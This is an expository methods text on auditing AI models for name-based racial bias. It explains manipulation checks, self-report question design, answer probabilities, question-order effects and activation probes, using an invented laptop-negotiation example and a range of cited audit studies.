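# Manipulation checks and mediation analysis for what an AI model perceived about its counterpart

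## What a manipulation check is and why an audit of a model needs one

A manipulation check measures whether an experiment changed what it was meant to change. Psychologists need such checks because they cannot directly control much of what they study, such as fear or a belief about another person. They show people a film or a story and hope it produces the fear or belief. People who audit AI models for discrimination have much the same problem. They can change a name in a prompt, but they cannot directly control what the model infers about race from it. If the model then treats two names differently, the auditors still do not know what it inferred from them.

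In an invented example, a retailer has an AI model haggle with buyers over refurbished laptops. An auditor runs the same negotiation a thousand times, changing only the buyer's name. Buyers called Emily or Greg get 9% off on average, and buyers called Lakisha or Jamal get 6%. The selling agent is the *audited model*, and the buyer is its *counterpart*, meaning whoever the audited model deals with or decides about. The name is the *cue*, the part of the prompt that the auditor varies to signal an identity. The gap of three percentage points is the *disparity*, the average difference in the model's decisions between two versions of the cue.

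If the gap is larger than chance would produce, the auditor knows that the names caused it, but not yet why. Most people who hear the result will conclude that the agent took Lakisha to be Black and cut her discount for that reason. But the agent may have taken her to be short of money, or it may have formed no view of her and responded to some stray association that the name had in its training text.

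A real audit comes close to this example. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) asked GPT-4 and several other models of its time what opening offer a user should make for a bicycle, a car or a house that a named person was selling. When the prompt gave no further detail, GPT-4 proposed markedly lower offers for bicycles and cars if the seller had a name common among Black Americans. The difference almost disappeared when the prompt included an estimated value. The paper notes that its design identifies the effect of names, not of race. US law makes the same distinction by treating a decision conditioned on race (disparate treatment) differently from a neutral practice that falls harder on one group without a sound justification (disparate impact). The paper presents its result as evidence of disparate impact only.

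### Attribute, cue, perception and report

Auditors can easily confuse what the counterpart is, what the prompt signals about it, what the model infers about it, and what the model will report to them.

The counterpart's true attribute is its actual race, class, region or AI status. The buyer in the laptop audit has no true attribute, because the auditor made Lakisha up. Real buyers do have a race, and their names can mislead an agent about it. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) used New York birth records in which 80% of the children named Jamal had Black mothers. If an agent gives every Jamal a smaller discount because it perceives him as Black, the other 20% get the smaller discount for the same reason.

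An audit's cue is one of many ways to signal a group, and models respond differently to different cues. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, measured how far names, dialect, earlier conversation and outright statements of race shifted three models' answers from those they gave with no cue. Across prompts, the shifts for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when the same kind of cue signalled both groups, but the shifts for a single group under different kinds of cue correlated at only about 0.66. So a finding about Black-sounding names is first evidence of how models respond to names, and it may not hold for other cues that signal the same group.

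The perceived attribute is the race, class, region or AI status that the model assigns to the counterpart, correctly or not. "Perceived" here means that something in the model's computation represents the attribute and can influence the output. The word implies nothing about whether the model has experiences.

The report is the model's answer when asked which attribute the counterpart has. It can differ from the perceived attribute, though auditors are tempted to treat the two as the same because reports are easy to collect. A model may assign a race but decline to name it. It may also infer a race only because it was asked, having made no such inference while setting the discount.

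### Where manipulation checks come from

*Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, 2018) traces the idea to the social psychologist Leon Festinger. In one of the first articles on laboratory experiments as a research method, Festinger warned that experimenters can rarely assume their procedures will produce the state they have in mind. Stanley Schachter, for example, wanted to know whether anxious people seek company. He had a stern experimenter in a white coat tell participants that they were about to receive electric shocks. Participants then filled out an anxiety scale, which served as the manipulation check, before being asked whether they would rather wait alone or with others. In follow-up experiments, the scale showed that the threat of shocks no longer raised anxiety significantly. Without it, Schachter could have read those experiments as evidence that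 anxiety has no effect on the wish for company.

He then regrouped the participants by how anxious they said they were, and the link between anxiety and wanting company reappeared. An auditor can do the same with a model by sorting its runs by the race it says its counterpart is, instead of by the name it was shown. Hauser and his co-authors point out that the regrouped comparison is only a correlation, because the experimenter randomly assigned the threat but not the anxiety.

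Manipulation checks are harder to run in experiments on discrimination by name. In a correspondence audit, researchers send out fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name and count the replies. The employers don't know about the experiment, so researchers can't ask them how they perceived the name and can at best test the names beforehand on other people. Gaddis searched for every such study since 1970 that signalled race by name and found 89. Fewer than one in five had tested how people perceive the names, and more than a third had reused names from earlier published lists. He then showed 200 first names to 7,881 people online and asked what race or ethnicity they associated with each. When the first names were paired with a surname common among Black Americans, more than 95% of respondents took Tanisha to be Black, but fewer than 65% did so for Jasmine and Kaylah,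 which he also counted as Black names.

### When readers miss the cue

Rogalin and DeLeón (2023), in *When Race Is Not Enough*, chose the name Tanisha because it seemed a safe way to signal that a character is Black. They gave 162 undergraduates a short story about a 32-year-old middle-class mother and varied whether she had kept her job after the birth, whether she was happy with that decision, and whether her name was Jennifer or Tanisha. After several other questions, the students gave their best guess of her race. Only 42% answered correctly, while 32.7% picked the wrong race and 25.3% ticked "I don't remember". Among students who read about Tanisha, only 28% identified her as Black. In a second study, with 221 students, the story stated the mother's race outright, and 84.6% answered correctly.

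Suppose that the students in the first study had rated Jennifer and Tanisha as equally good mothers. They might have held Black and white mothers to the same standard, or most of them might never have thought of Tanisha as Black. In the second case, the ratings would not show how they judge Black mothers. A weak cue can make a real difference in judgment hard to detect. Say that a student who takes the mother to be Black rates her ten points lower, on a 100-point scale, than a student who does not. If 28% of Tanisha's readers take her to be Black and none of Jennifer's do, the average ratings differ by only 2.8 points. With about eighty students per name, random variation can easily hide a gap that small.

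A person who fails the check may still have been affected by the manipulation. A student may have pictured a Black mother while rating her and forgotten her race a few questions later, and Rogalin and DeLeón list forgetting among the possible explanations. In *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings*, 68% of the sample failed the checks, and the researchers thought their materials might have influenced some of these participants who didn't notice the influence. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* raises a related concern about psychology in general, that a check may test whether people recall an event correctly but not whether it put them in the intended state.

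The same ambiguity arises in audits of AI models. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five current models about hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications identical except for the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. They planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings and showed that their statistics could detect them. This tested the analysis, but not whether the models registered the names as signals of race. They acknowledge that weak or uneven perception of the names could have shrunk the differences, and that they did not measure this perception.

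Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) ran a manipulation check in *AgentFairBench*. They showed 30 names, one at a time, to four models from three vendors and asked what each name conveyed. All four models recovered the intended race every time, though some also read lower status into the Black-coded names. This suggests that the names work as a cue for race, but Morla and her co-authors presented them with no application attached, and they note that context could shift the reading. In people, readings of a name seen alone can differ greatly from answers given after a story, as with Gaddis's 95% and Rogalin and DeLeón's 28% for the same first name. The result also doesn't carry over to Vohra and Ravikiran's null result, because they borrowed the applicant profiles from *AgentFairBench* but took their names from a different database.

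### Activations, probes and mediators

Most human experiments can check what a participant perceived only by asking. An auditor of a model can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes a text. A language model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand numbers long, and the next layer uses those lists as its input. Anything the selling agent has inferred from the name Lakisha must be somewhere in these numbers to affect the discount, unless the agent has already written it down in its own text. Activations change with the prompt, whereas the model's weights were fixed in training and are the same for every buyer.

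Nobody can look at several thousand numbers and see a race in them, and so researchers use a probe, a simple classifier that they train to predict an attribute from a model's activations. The auditor runs many texts through the model, each with a known label (say, names that people read as Black or as white), saves the activations at one layer and fits a formula such as

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

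Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. If the probe also gives the right answer for names that were not in its training set, the activations hold information that correlates with race. This doesn't show that the model uses that information, since the auditor fitted $w$ and the model may not compute the same sum.

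A mediator is a variable that the cue changes and that in turn changes the decision. Hauser and his co-authors give the example of attractive people who persuade better because others think them more intelligent, which makes perceived intelligence the mediator. In the laptop audit, the suspected mediator is perceived race, and perceived income is an obvious alternative. The part of the disparity that runs through a given mediator is the indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect. A report and a probe's output are both measurements of the mediator, and they can be wrong in different ways.

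### What the auditor has to establish

To say that the agent gave Lakisha a smaller discount because it took her to be Black, the auditor needs four claims to hold:

1. The cue changed the model's perception.
2. The measurement tracks that perception.
3. The perception changed the decision.
4. Nothing else the cue carried explains the result.

A manipulation check tests whether the cue changed the perception, and it is only as good as its measure of that perception. If the agent answers "Black" when asked about Lakisha's race, but would have set the same discount without ever computing her race, the check passes even though the explanation based on perceived race is false. The agent might also register her race while the discount depends only on how much money it expects her to have. Ruling out this second possibility requires information equivalence as well as a good measure of perceived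 race. Information equivalence means that a cue changes beliefs about the intended attribute and about no other relevant one. Psychologists require the same of their own manipulations, and *Making inferential leaps* describes the right manipulation as one that changes only the intended construct.

The work goes better in a slightly different order. An auditor can first ask the model what it perceived, read its activations, and find out where its answers mislead. The auditor can then look for what else the name conveyed, before testing whether the perception changed the decision, because the effect of an overlooked factor such as perceived income could be mistaken for an effect of perceived race. Only then does it make sense to divide the disparity into a part that runs through perceived race and a part that does not, or to change the perception directly and see whether the discount changes.

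### How a model differs from a human subject

Hauser and his co-authors' main complaint about manipulation checks is that asking the question can affect the participant. In one experiment they cite, people who were asked to rate their anger showed a different cardiovascular response to the provocation from people who were not. A check before the decision may therefore change the decision, and a check after it may reflect the decision instead of the state that led to it. Researchers studying people can work around this by recruiting extra groups who are never asked the question.

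Manipulation checks are easier to run on a model than on human participants, because a model that keeps no memory between conversations starts every run from the same point. The auditor can have it set a discount in one run and ask it about the buyer's race in another, with the prompt identical up to that request. The auditor can also give the same model the same buyer named Emily in one run and Lakisha in another, whereas a student who had just read a story about Jennifer would surely notice if it were repeated with the name Tanisha. Forgetting is also less of a concern, at least with a short prompt, because the name is still in the text when the auditor asks about the buyer.

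A model can start from the same point and still give a different answer. Morla and her co-authors repeated identical requests, and the score came back unchanged 97.3% of the time for a model they ran themselves with the randomness setting at zero. For three models they reached through a vendor's service, the figures were 55.6%, 45.1% and 34.8%. A run in which the model names a race therefore does not exactly reproduce the run in which it set the discount, so the auditor has to compare averages over many repetitions. A model without memory may also work out what a request is testing. Vohra and Ravikiran put one application under four names in a single prompt and later asked the models, in an open question, what the request had been for. Of the answers, 89% called it a test of fairness or bias.

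The larger difference is that an auditor can access a model's internal activations. The auditor can record them while the agent sets the discount, without asking it anything, which comes close to the unobtrusive measures that Hauser and his co-authors recommend for people. The auditor can also do something a psychologist cannot do with a human participant, which is to change the activations during the run, so that the model processes the name Lakisha but the activations that represent her race take the values they would have had for Emily. Both methods require the model's weights, and only two of Vohra and Ravikiran's five models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, have weights that anyone can download. For the other three, an outside auditor has only the model's text output.

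## Asking the model what it perceived

An auditor who has only a model's text output can still ask the model about its counterpart. In the laptop audit, the auditor would send the selling agent everything it had when it set Lakisha's discount, then ask about her race instead of asking for a price. This works on any model and takes little effort. But the wording, the permitted answers, the surrounding text and the question's place in the conversation can all change the agent's report, even if its perception of the buyer stays the same.

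### Wording and answer format

The most open format is free text, which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) used with eight models. The audit rewrote real applications for teaching jobs so that names, titles and pronouns signalled a chosen race and gender. It then showed each model the whole application and asked only for the applicant's race and gender. GPT-3.5 sorted the replies into categories. Among replies that named a race, the race closely matched the intended one. Three of the weaker models (Claude 2, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B) sometimes named no race or gender, because they refused or their reply made no sense.

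Free-text answers preserve the model's refusals and hedges, but someone then has to decide how to code an answer like "possibly African American, though a name is weak evidence". If a second model does the coding, its mistakes affect the results, so the auditor should check a sample by hand.

A forced choice, in which the auditor lists the races and tells the model to pick one, avoids the sorting. But the model then names a race even if it had inferred none while setting the discount. Adding "unknown" to the list lets the model report that it inferred none, but it also lets a model that avoids talking about race decline to answer, and the auditor can't tell the two cases apart. Running both versions helps. Suppose the agent answers "unknown" for Lakisha in 80% of runs when it can, and "Black" in 98% of runs when it must choose a race. The agent can evidently connect the name with a race,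 but these answers don't show whether it did so while haggling.

The order of the options matters too. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale in half of its survey prompts and found that average answers moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model had only about 3.5 billion parameters, which the paper suggests may be one reason the shift was so large. Still, shuffling the list of races from run to run is easy. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) also varied whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its exact text, and an auditor can make the same comparison just as easily.

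Whether the answer describes the model's own perception or other people's depends on how the question is worded. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) checked the names in its test prompts by asking human raters which race "most people" would associate with each one. A model can answer that question correctly from general knowledge about American names, without having assigned a race to the buyer. "What is this buyer's race?" comes closer to measuring what the model perceived, though the model would probably refuse to answer it more often.

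Auditors will often want to ask about class or region as well as race. Putting each question in a separate request prevents one question from influencing the answer to another. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), a Gemini model answered 36 survey items in a single request, in the role of each of 1,141 invented people. Up to 14% of these personas changed their answer to an item when the items came in the same order twice, and up to 32% did when the order was random.

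### Answer probabilities and the Trust Game

Instead of collecting hundreds of answers and counting them, an auditor can sometimes read the model's probabilities directly. Before a language model writes its next token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write. If the prompt ends with a True/False question about the buyer's race, the probabilities of "True" and "False" show how the answers would split. A convenient summary is the log-odds:

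$$\ell = \log \Pr(\text{True}) - \log \Pr(\text{False})$$

The log-odds are zero when the two answers are equally likely and positive when "True" is more likely. If "True" has probability 0.6 and "False" has 0.3, the log-odds are $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The remaining 0.1 is on other tokens.

Wei, Carvalho and Stamper (2024), in *Uncovering Name-Based Biases in Large Language Models Through Simulated Trust Game*, used log-odds to choose names for players in the Trust Game. In this game, one player decides how much money to pass to a second player, who receives three times the amount and may send some back. The players had titles and surnames, such as Ms. Lopez and Mr. Tsosie, and three models that are now long out of date, Llama2-13B, Mistral-7B and Phi-2, predicted how much the first player would pass.

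They wanted surnames that each model would connect with the intended race, which census data alone couldn't guarantee. Their census-based ranking put Williams first among surnames for Black Americans, yet fewer than half of the people called Williams identify as Black. So for each of five races they started with up to 400 surnames, added "Mr." or "Ms.", and asked each model whether a statement such as "Mr. Johnson is African American" was true or false. A name qualified only if its log-odds were highest for the race that the human data had assigned to it. For each model, they then kept the 34 qualifying names per race with the widest gap between the most likely race and the second most likely.

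With this procedure, the names pass the manipulation check before the experiment begins. But the results apply to names the model classifies unusually clearly, and a real selling agent will also meet many buyers whose names are more ambiguous, such as Williams.

The probabilities were more trustworthy for some models than for others. When the question was about Mr. Johnson, Phi-2 put 96% of its probability on the two permitted answers, Llama2-13B put 67% on them, and Mistral-7B put only 43%. Wei and his co-authors rescaled the two probabilities to add up to one, which is standard, but for Mistral-7B this leaves out the 57% of probability that was on other responses.

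All of this worked only on base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama2-13B and Mistral-7B refused to infer a race from a name, so Wei and colleagues gave them the surnames that their base versions had selected. The tuned models' predictions still varied with the surname. A model's refusal to name a race is therefore no evidence that the name didn't affect its decision. Nobody knows, however, whether the tuned models inferred race, as their base versions did, or responded to something else in the surnames.

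When an instruction-tuned model does answer, its probabilities can be less informative than they look. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) put pairs of yes/no questions to only one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and read the probabilities of the two answers. For 17 of 18 pairs, the model gave nearly all the probability to a single answer. Changing which label stood for which answer altered several of the results. If the selling agent gives "Black" a probability of 0.99, the figure may reflect tuned models' tendency to give one answer nearly all the probability, so it is a poor measure of how strongly the agent associates Lakisha with a race. Auditors can easily adopt Kang's precautions by swapping the labels and checking whether the probabilities vary at all across names before reading them as degrees of belief.

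### The name alone or the whole prompt

Showing a model a name by itself takes little effort and shows what the name conveys to the model in general. For *AgentFairBench*, Morla and colleagues showed four models 30 names, five for each combination of two genders and three groups (white, Black and Hispanic). Two of the models ran on a vendor's service, and two had downloadable weights, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen. Each call asked what race, gender and socioeconomic status the name suggested, and how familiar the name was on a scale from 1 to 5. Ten human volunteers then rated the same names.

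| Reading of the name | Four models | Ten human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Intended race | 100% of ratings | 100% of ratings |
| Gender | unanimous for 93% of names | intended gender in 97.3% of ratings |
| Black-coded names: lower status | from 0% (Qwen) to 93% of ratings | 56% of ratings |
| White-coded names: lower status | 0% of ratings | 0% of ratings |
| Hispanic-coded names: foreign-born | 70% (Llama) and 100% (Qwen) of ratings | 95% of ratings |
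| Mean familiarity of Black-coded names | 2.37 and 2.87 (the two hosted models) | 3.01 |

Models that label a name "Black" can differ widely in the status they infer from it. One model inferred lower status from nearly every Black-coded name and Qwen from none, while the human raters fell in between. The difference did not depend on whether a model was hosted or downloadable, so an auditor could not have predicted it from the type of model. Birthplace posed a similar problem for Hispanic-coded names, which the Llama and Qwen raters called foreign-born more often than other names. Neither rater called more than 10% of the other names foreign-born. Morla and her co-authors therefore decline to interpret any result for Hispanic-coded names as an effect of race.

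The status figures are harder to interpret because each model in the panel answered about race and status in the same call, so its answer about race may have influenced its answer about status. Asking about them in separate calls would show whether the 93% figure changes.

The first of two caveats from Morla and her co-authors is that the check may be circular, because a model's answers about a name may come from the same associations that the benchmark is trying to measure. This matters more if the goal is to learn what the names signal to people, which requires human raters, and theirs were ten volunteers they had recruited themselves. An auditor who wants to know what the audited model perceived is looking for that model's own associations, but has to ask that same model. Three hosted models made the benchmark's decisions and the panel had only two hosted raters, so at least one of the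 three never rated the names. Status readings ranged from 0% to 93%, so another model's answers are a poor substitute.

Their second caveat is that models may read a name differently in context than in isolation. Even a title can change the result. While choosing surnames, Wei and colleagues noticed that Phi-2 identified "Mr. Bean" as white but not "Ms. Bean". A full application contains many more cues. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, a simple classifier could still predict applicants' race and gender quite accurately after the auditors had removed names, pronouns, colleges and other obvious indicators. The remaining details can support or contradict the name, and a question about the name alone misses them. The auditors removed details that might clash with the new identity, such as a mention of a husband, and asked the model about race with the full application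 attached.

An auditor should therefore use the whole prompt for the main check and the name-only version for diagnosis. If the selling agent identifies Lakisha as Black when given only her name but answers "unknown" when given the negotiation, something in the negotiation has weakened the cue or made the agent less likely to report the race it inferred. The check must also cover every kind of cue in the audit, since Tonneau and colleagues found across 14.8 million prompts that names and dialects are not interchangeable.

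Young and Matthews (2026) skipped this check in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, which left their null result as ambiguous as Vohra and Ravikiran's. They collected 58,080 responses from 17 models about patients in pain, stating race and sex outright in half of the design and using names in the other half. None of their 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction across the whole study. On the 50 cases that clinicians had written, 15 of 17 model configurations rated Black patients' pain slightly higher than white patients' when the prompt stated race, and 12 of 17 did so when it gave only a name. The median difference was 0.03 points out of 10 with stated race and 0.02 with names. It may be smaller with names because the models didn't connect the names with race, or because they did and it mattered less. Young and Matthews acknowledge that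 nobody had validated how models perceive these names. The clinical cases used a list of about 80 first names and 14 of the models, so asking each model once about each name would have added roughly 1,100 requests.

### Before the decision, after it, or in a separate copy

Within a single conversation, asking a model about its counterpart's race before it sets a discount can change the discount, and asking afterward can let the discount change what the model reports, as with a human participant. This is because the first answer stays in the text the model uses to produce the second.

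Survey researchers can't copy a respondent, so they have argued for years about whether to measure a possible mediator before or after the outcome. *Survey Design, Order Effects, and Causal Mediation Analysis* (2021) reports no consensus. In its replication exercise, the order could change the conclusions of a mediation analysis even when the treatment's overall effect stayed about the same, and the paper recommends randomising the order in most cases. Blackwell, Yamamoto and colleagues analysed a related trade-off for traits that make a treatment work better on some people than on others. Measuring the trait before the treatment can prime people to react differently to it, but if the trait is measured afterwards, the treatment may already have changed the answer. These effects are not necessarily large in practice. *Where to Place Sensitive Questions* varied the position of questions about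 racial and gender attitudes, found only inconsistent effects on the outcomes, and judged the measures robust overall.

That reassurance may not apply to language models. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) repeated an experiment on affordable housing with human respondents and four models, and randomised whether the question about nearby or distant housing came first. The order significantly changed the estimated effect of distance in every model but not in the human sample. The study did not compare the models with the humans directly, so it doesn't establish that models are more sensitive to question order.

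*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Armstrong tested 22 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. He asked a model a yes/no question about something, wrote the model's answer for it, and then asked a different question about the same thing. For example, he asked whether chess is a sport and then whether it is mainly a hobby. The two versions of each conversation were identical except for one token, the "Yes" or "No" in the first answer. Armstrong measured the difference between the two versions in the log-odds of "Yes" on the second question, and repeated this for 3,600 pairs of questions about 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups.

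The first answer influenced the second even though nothing in the conversation called for consistency. Because Armstrong chose the first answer himself, the effect doesn't depend on that answer reflecting the model's own judgment. In an audit, the race an agent names could therefore affect the discount it then offers, even if the agent was guessing. If the check comes after the decision, the discount could distort the agent's answer in the same way.

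How much such a shift matters depends on how close the decision was. A shift of 1.1 in the log-odds can lower the model's probability of saying "Yes" from 99% to about 97%, which hardly anyone would notice, or from 60% to about 33%. An early question about race can therefore do the most damage in borderline cases, which are also where disparities are easiest to find.

The auditor also can't estimate the shift once and subtract it, because the second answer moved toward the first in some of Armstrong's pairs and away from it in others. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, changing the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) reversed the internal mechanism behind the effect. Both versions of each conversation contained the first question, so Armstrong's comparison isolates the effect of the answer. Raising the subject of race might have an effect of its own, which his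 figures wouldn't include.

Asking the race question in a separate copy of the conversation avoids these problems. The auditor saves the transcript up to the point where the agent would set the discount, lets the original continue, and adds the question at the end of the copy. The discount and the answer about race then can't influence each other. The system prompt should stay the same in both, given what Armstrong found when he changed it.

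In a one-shot decision such as rating an application, a copy's report reflects only the prompt, so the auditor can't match it to a particular rating. In haggling, the buyer and the agent first exchange several messages, which vary between runs even when the buyer's name doesn't. A copy of one run's transcript includes those messages, so its report carries some information about that run. The auditor can also copy the transcript after each message and check whether the reported race changes from "unknown" to "Black", perhaps after the buyer writes something in dialect.

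For most audits, asking in a separate copy is the best of the three placements, though even there the question itself may prompt the inference. Asking before or after the decision is mainly useful as an extra condition, to measure how much the question changes the discount or the discount changes the report.

### What the auditor should report

Readers need the exact wording of the question and the system prompt, the list of options and how their order varied, the model version, and the sampling settings. Young and Matthews saved the complete request and response for every call to a hosted model, which is better than describing the calls in prose.

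The auditor should also report how often the model's answer changed between identical requests, so that readers don't mistake ordinary variation for a difference between two names.

The main result belongs in a confusion matrix, which sets the race that the cue was meant to signal against the race that the model reported. Refusals and "unknown" need columns of their own. Here is an invented example for the selling agent, with 1,000 runs for each pair of names:

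| Buyer's name | Black | White | Other race | Unknown | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakisha or Jamal | 620 | 40 | 10 | 230 | 100 |
| Emily or Greg | 10 | 380 | 10 | 540 | 60 |

If an auditor drops the last two columns, the agent identified the intended race in 93% of the remaining runs for Lakisha and Jamal and 95% for Emily and Greg. Over all runs, the figures are 62% and 38%. The most relevant number for the manipulation check is the difference between the pairs in how often the agent reported "Black", which is 61 percentage points (62% minus 1%). The agent also named a race much more often for Lakisha and Jamal than for Emily and Greg, perhaps because it treats white as a default that needs no mention or because Emily and Greg are weaker signals of race.

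Refusals need a separate test, because dropping them can bias the comparison if they are more common for one group. Young and Matthews tested whether their 70 invalid answers were spread unevenly across patient identities. They shuffled the invalid answers at random among the identities within each case and found that the real pattern was no more uneven than chance would produce. An auditor can run the same test on refusals to name a race.

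Each audited model needs its own matrix, with a breakdown by individual name. In the first part of Young and Matthews' study, the model gemma3 seemed to rate the pain of every other group higher than that of white men, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two white male names. The average difference was 0.133 points when the comparison was with Greg Baker and 0.010 when it was with Todd Walsh.

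## Reading the perceived attribute from the model's activations

A probe still works when a model refuses to name a race or answers "unknown", because it needs only the activations from the negotiation itself. But it is hard to tell whether the probe has detected the race the agent perceived or something merely correlated with it.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a dashboard that sits beside a chatbot and shows users, as they chat, the age, gender, education and socioeconomic status that probes read from the chatbot's activations. In a study with 19 people, the readings were correct 78% of the time after six turns. They designed the dashboard for users, but an auditor can apply the same kind of probe to any counterpart.

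### Training a probe and applying it

The auditor starts by collecting conversations that leave little doubt about the user's race, such as one in which the user writes "I am a Black woman", and labels each with that race. This label substitutes for the race that the model assigned to the user, which the auditor can't find out without the probe. The training set also needs conversations that contain no information about race. The labels shouldn't correlate with any other feature of the conversations. If the Black users mostly ask about phones and the white users about laptops, the probe can score well by detecting the product.

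The auditor must also choose a layer and a token position. In a standard language model, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the text before it, so the position must come after the name. The last token before the agent states its price is a natural choice, because the agent has processed the whole negotiation by then. The best layer isn't known in advance, so the auditor can fit a probe at every layer and compare the probes on held-out labelled conversations. Picking the layer that shows the largest difference between Lakisha and Emily would bias the check toward passing.

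With several groups, the auditor can fit one classifier per group, each separating that group from all the others, as Chen and her co-authors did:

$$p_k = \sigma(w_k \cdot h_{\ell,t} + b_k)$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights and constant for group $k$. The probe predicts the group with the highest $p_k$. Fitting means choosing the weights that make the known labels as probable as possible. With four thousand activations and a thousand conversations, a linear formula can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, so accuracy on the training conversations is useless as evidence.

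A useful test of the probe uses a different kind of cue from the one it was trained on. For example, a probe trained on explicit statements of race should also work on names or dialect. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) reports such representations in models with 1 to 24 billion parameters, which is some evidence that this can work. If the probe fails, it may have learned only the wording of the statements, or the model may not associate the test names with a race. The best names to start with are those the model identified easily in a name-only check.

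The auditor then applies the probe, with its weights now fixed, to the runs in which the agent sets the discount. As with the agent's reports, the main result is the difference between the names in how often the probe returns "Black".

### When probes and answers disagree

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, compared probes with three other measurements in 14,000 synthetic conversations. They used three open models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B) and 13 groups defined by age, gender, race or socioeconomic status. Each simulated user opened with a greeting that either stated a group or revealed nothing. Over the next six rounds, the user asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or being teased. Some conversations covered neutral topics, such as bread, and others covered stereotypical ones, such as miso soup for Asian users. Some users stated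 one group and then brought up topics stereotypical of another.

Neplenbroek and her co-authors trained the probes only on the greetings, each followed by "I think the race of this user is" or its equivalent for another attribute. The probes could return any of the groups or "no information". The researchers also used this sentence to measure surprisal, the negative log probability of a word. The group name with the lowest surprisal was the one the model rated most likely to come next. They also asked a direct question, such as "What is my race?", and five indirect questions per attribute, such as one asking for authors from the user's ethnic background. They counted an answer for a group only if it named that group and no other.

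The table gives results for users who stated their group in the greeting and then discussed neutral topics. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which the measurement at the end of the conversation matched the stated group.

| Model and attribute | Probe | Surprisal | Direct question | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, race | 99.8 | 91.6 | 41.4 | 57.8 |
| Gemma, socioeconomic status | 99.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
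| Llama, race | 91.0 | 98.8 | 89.3 | 89.9 |
| Llama, socioeconomic status | 99.0 | 99.8 | 97.4 | 21.0 |
| OLMo, race | 74.5 | 72.1 | 0.7 | 38.2 |
| OLMo, socioeconomic status | 92.2 | 100.0 | 6.6 | 0.3 |

Gemma's activations still held the user's socioeconomic status after six rounds, but the model never stated it when asked. Right after the greeting, it had answered correctly 61% of the time. Most of the missing answers were refusals or replies that named no group. An auditor who relied on direct questions would have concluded that Gemma no longer had the information. The score for indirect questions was also zero, but this is weaker evidence because the scoring counted only explicit mentions of a group and would have missed recommendations of "budget-friendly" options.

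The two internal measurements didn't always agree either. For gender in OLMo, the probe recovered the stated group in 44% of conversations, while surprisal recovered it in 90%. The measurements also conflicted when users didn't state their race and only discussed stereotypically Asian things. The figures in parentheses in this table come from conversations on neutral topics.

| Model | Probe: Asian | Surprisal: Asian | Direct question | Indirect questions |
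|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 98.8% (7.4%) | 98.4% (0.8%) | 0% (0%) | 0.2% (0%) |
| Llama | 24.6% (0%) | 0.8% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 25.8% (2.1%) |
| OLMo | 0% (0%) | 11.6% (4.8%) | 0% (0%) | 4.5% (2.9%) |

Both internal measurements classified nearly all of Gemma's users as Asian, but its answers almost never mentioned the group. They classified far fewer of Llama's users as Asian, and surprisal classified almost none that way, yet about a quarter of Llama's answers to indirect questions mentioned the group. So the internal readings didn't reliably indicate whether a model's answers would show a visible effect.

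Stereotypes could outweigh what users had said about themselves. When a white user discussed stereotypically Asian topics, Gemma's probe returned "Asian" in 68% of conversations and "white" in 32%. When asked directly, the model never called these users Asian, but it called them white only 11.6% of the time, down from 48.4% with neutral topics.

Neplenbroek and her co-authors then used the probes to change the models' activations. They added the probe's weights for a target group, multiplied by a constant $N$, at ten of the model's layers:

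$$h' = h + N w_k$$

When they steered toward the group the user had stated, that group had the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of conversations despite the stereotypes, and in all of them for many groups. The models also named the group more often in their answers. As $N$ increased, the answers eventually consisted only of the group's name. This suggests that the added weights at least partly promote the word itself, which can happen without changing what the model infers about the user.

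Steering toward "no information" mostly failed, and answers to indirect questions named the stereotyped group more often than before. This is possibly because the probe learned "no information" from greetings such as "Hi" and "How are you?", so its weights may represent a greeting rather than the absence of an assumption about race.

### The inserted sentence

An auditor who wants an unobtrusive measurement can't use this design unchanged. After "I think the race of this user is", the model has to name a race next, and the activations at that point are part of producing that name. The probe therefore measures something close to a forced-choice answer, and the model may have inferred a race only because the sentence prompted it to. Neplenbroek and her co-authors removed the sentence before continuing the conversation, so it couldn't affect later turns, but it could still affect the probe's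 reading.

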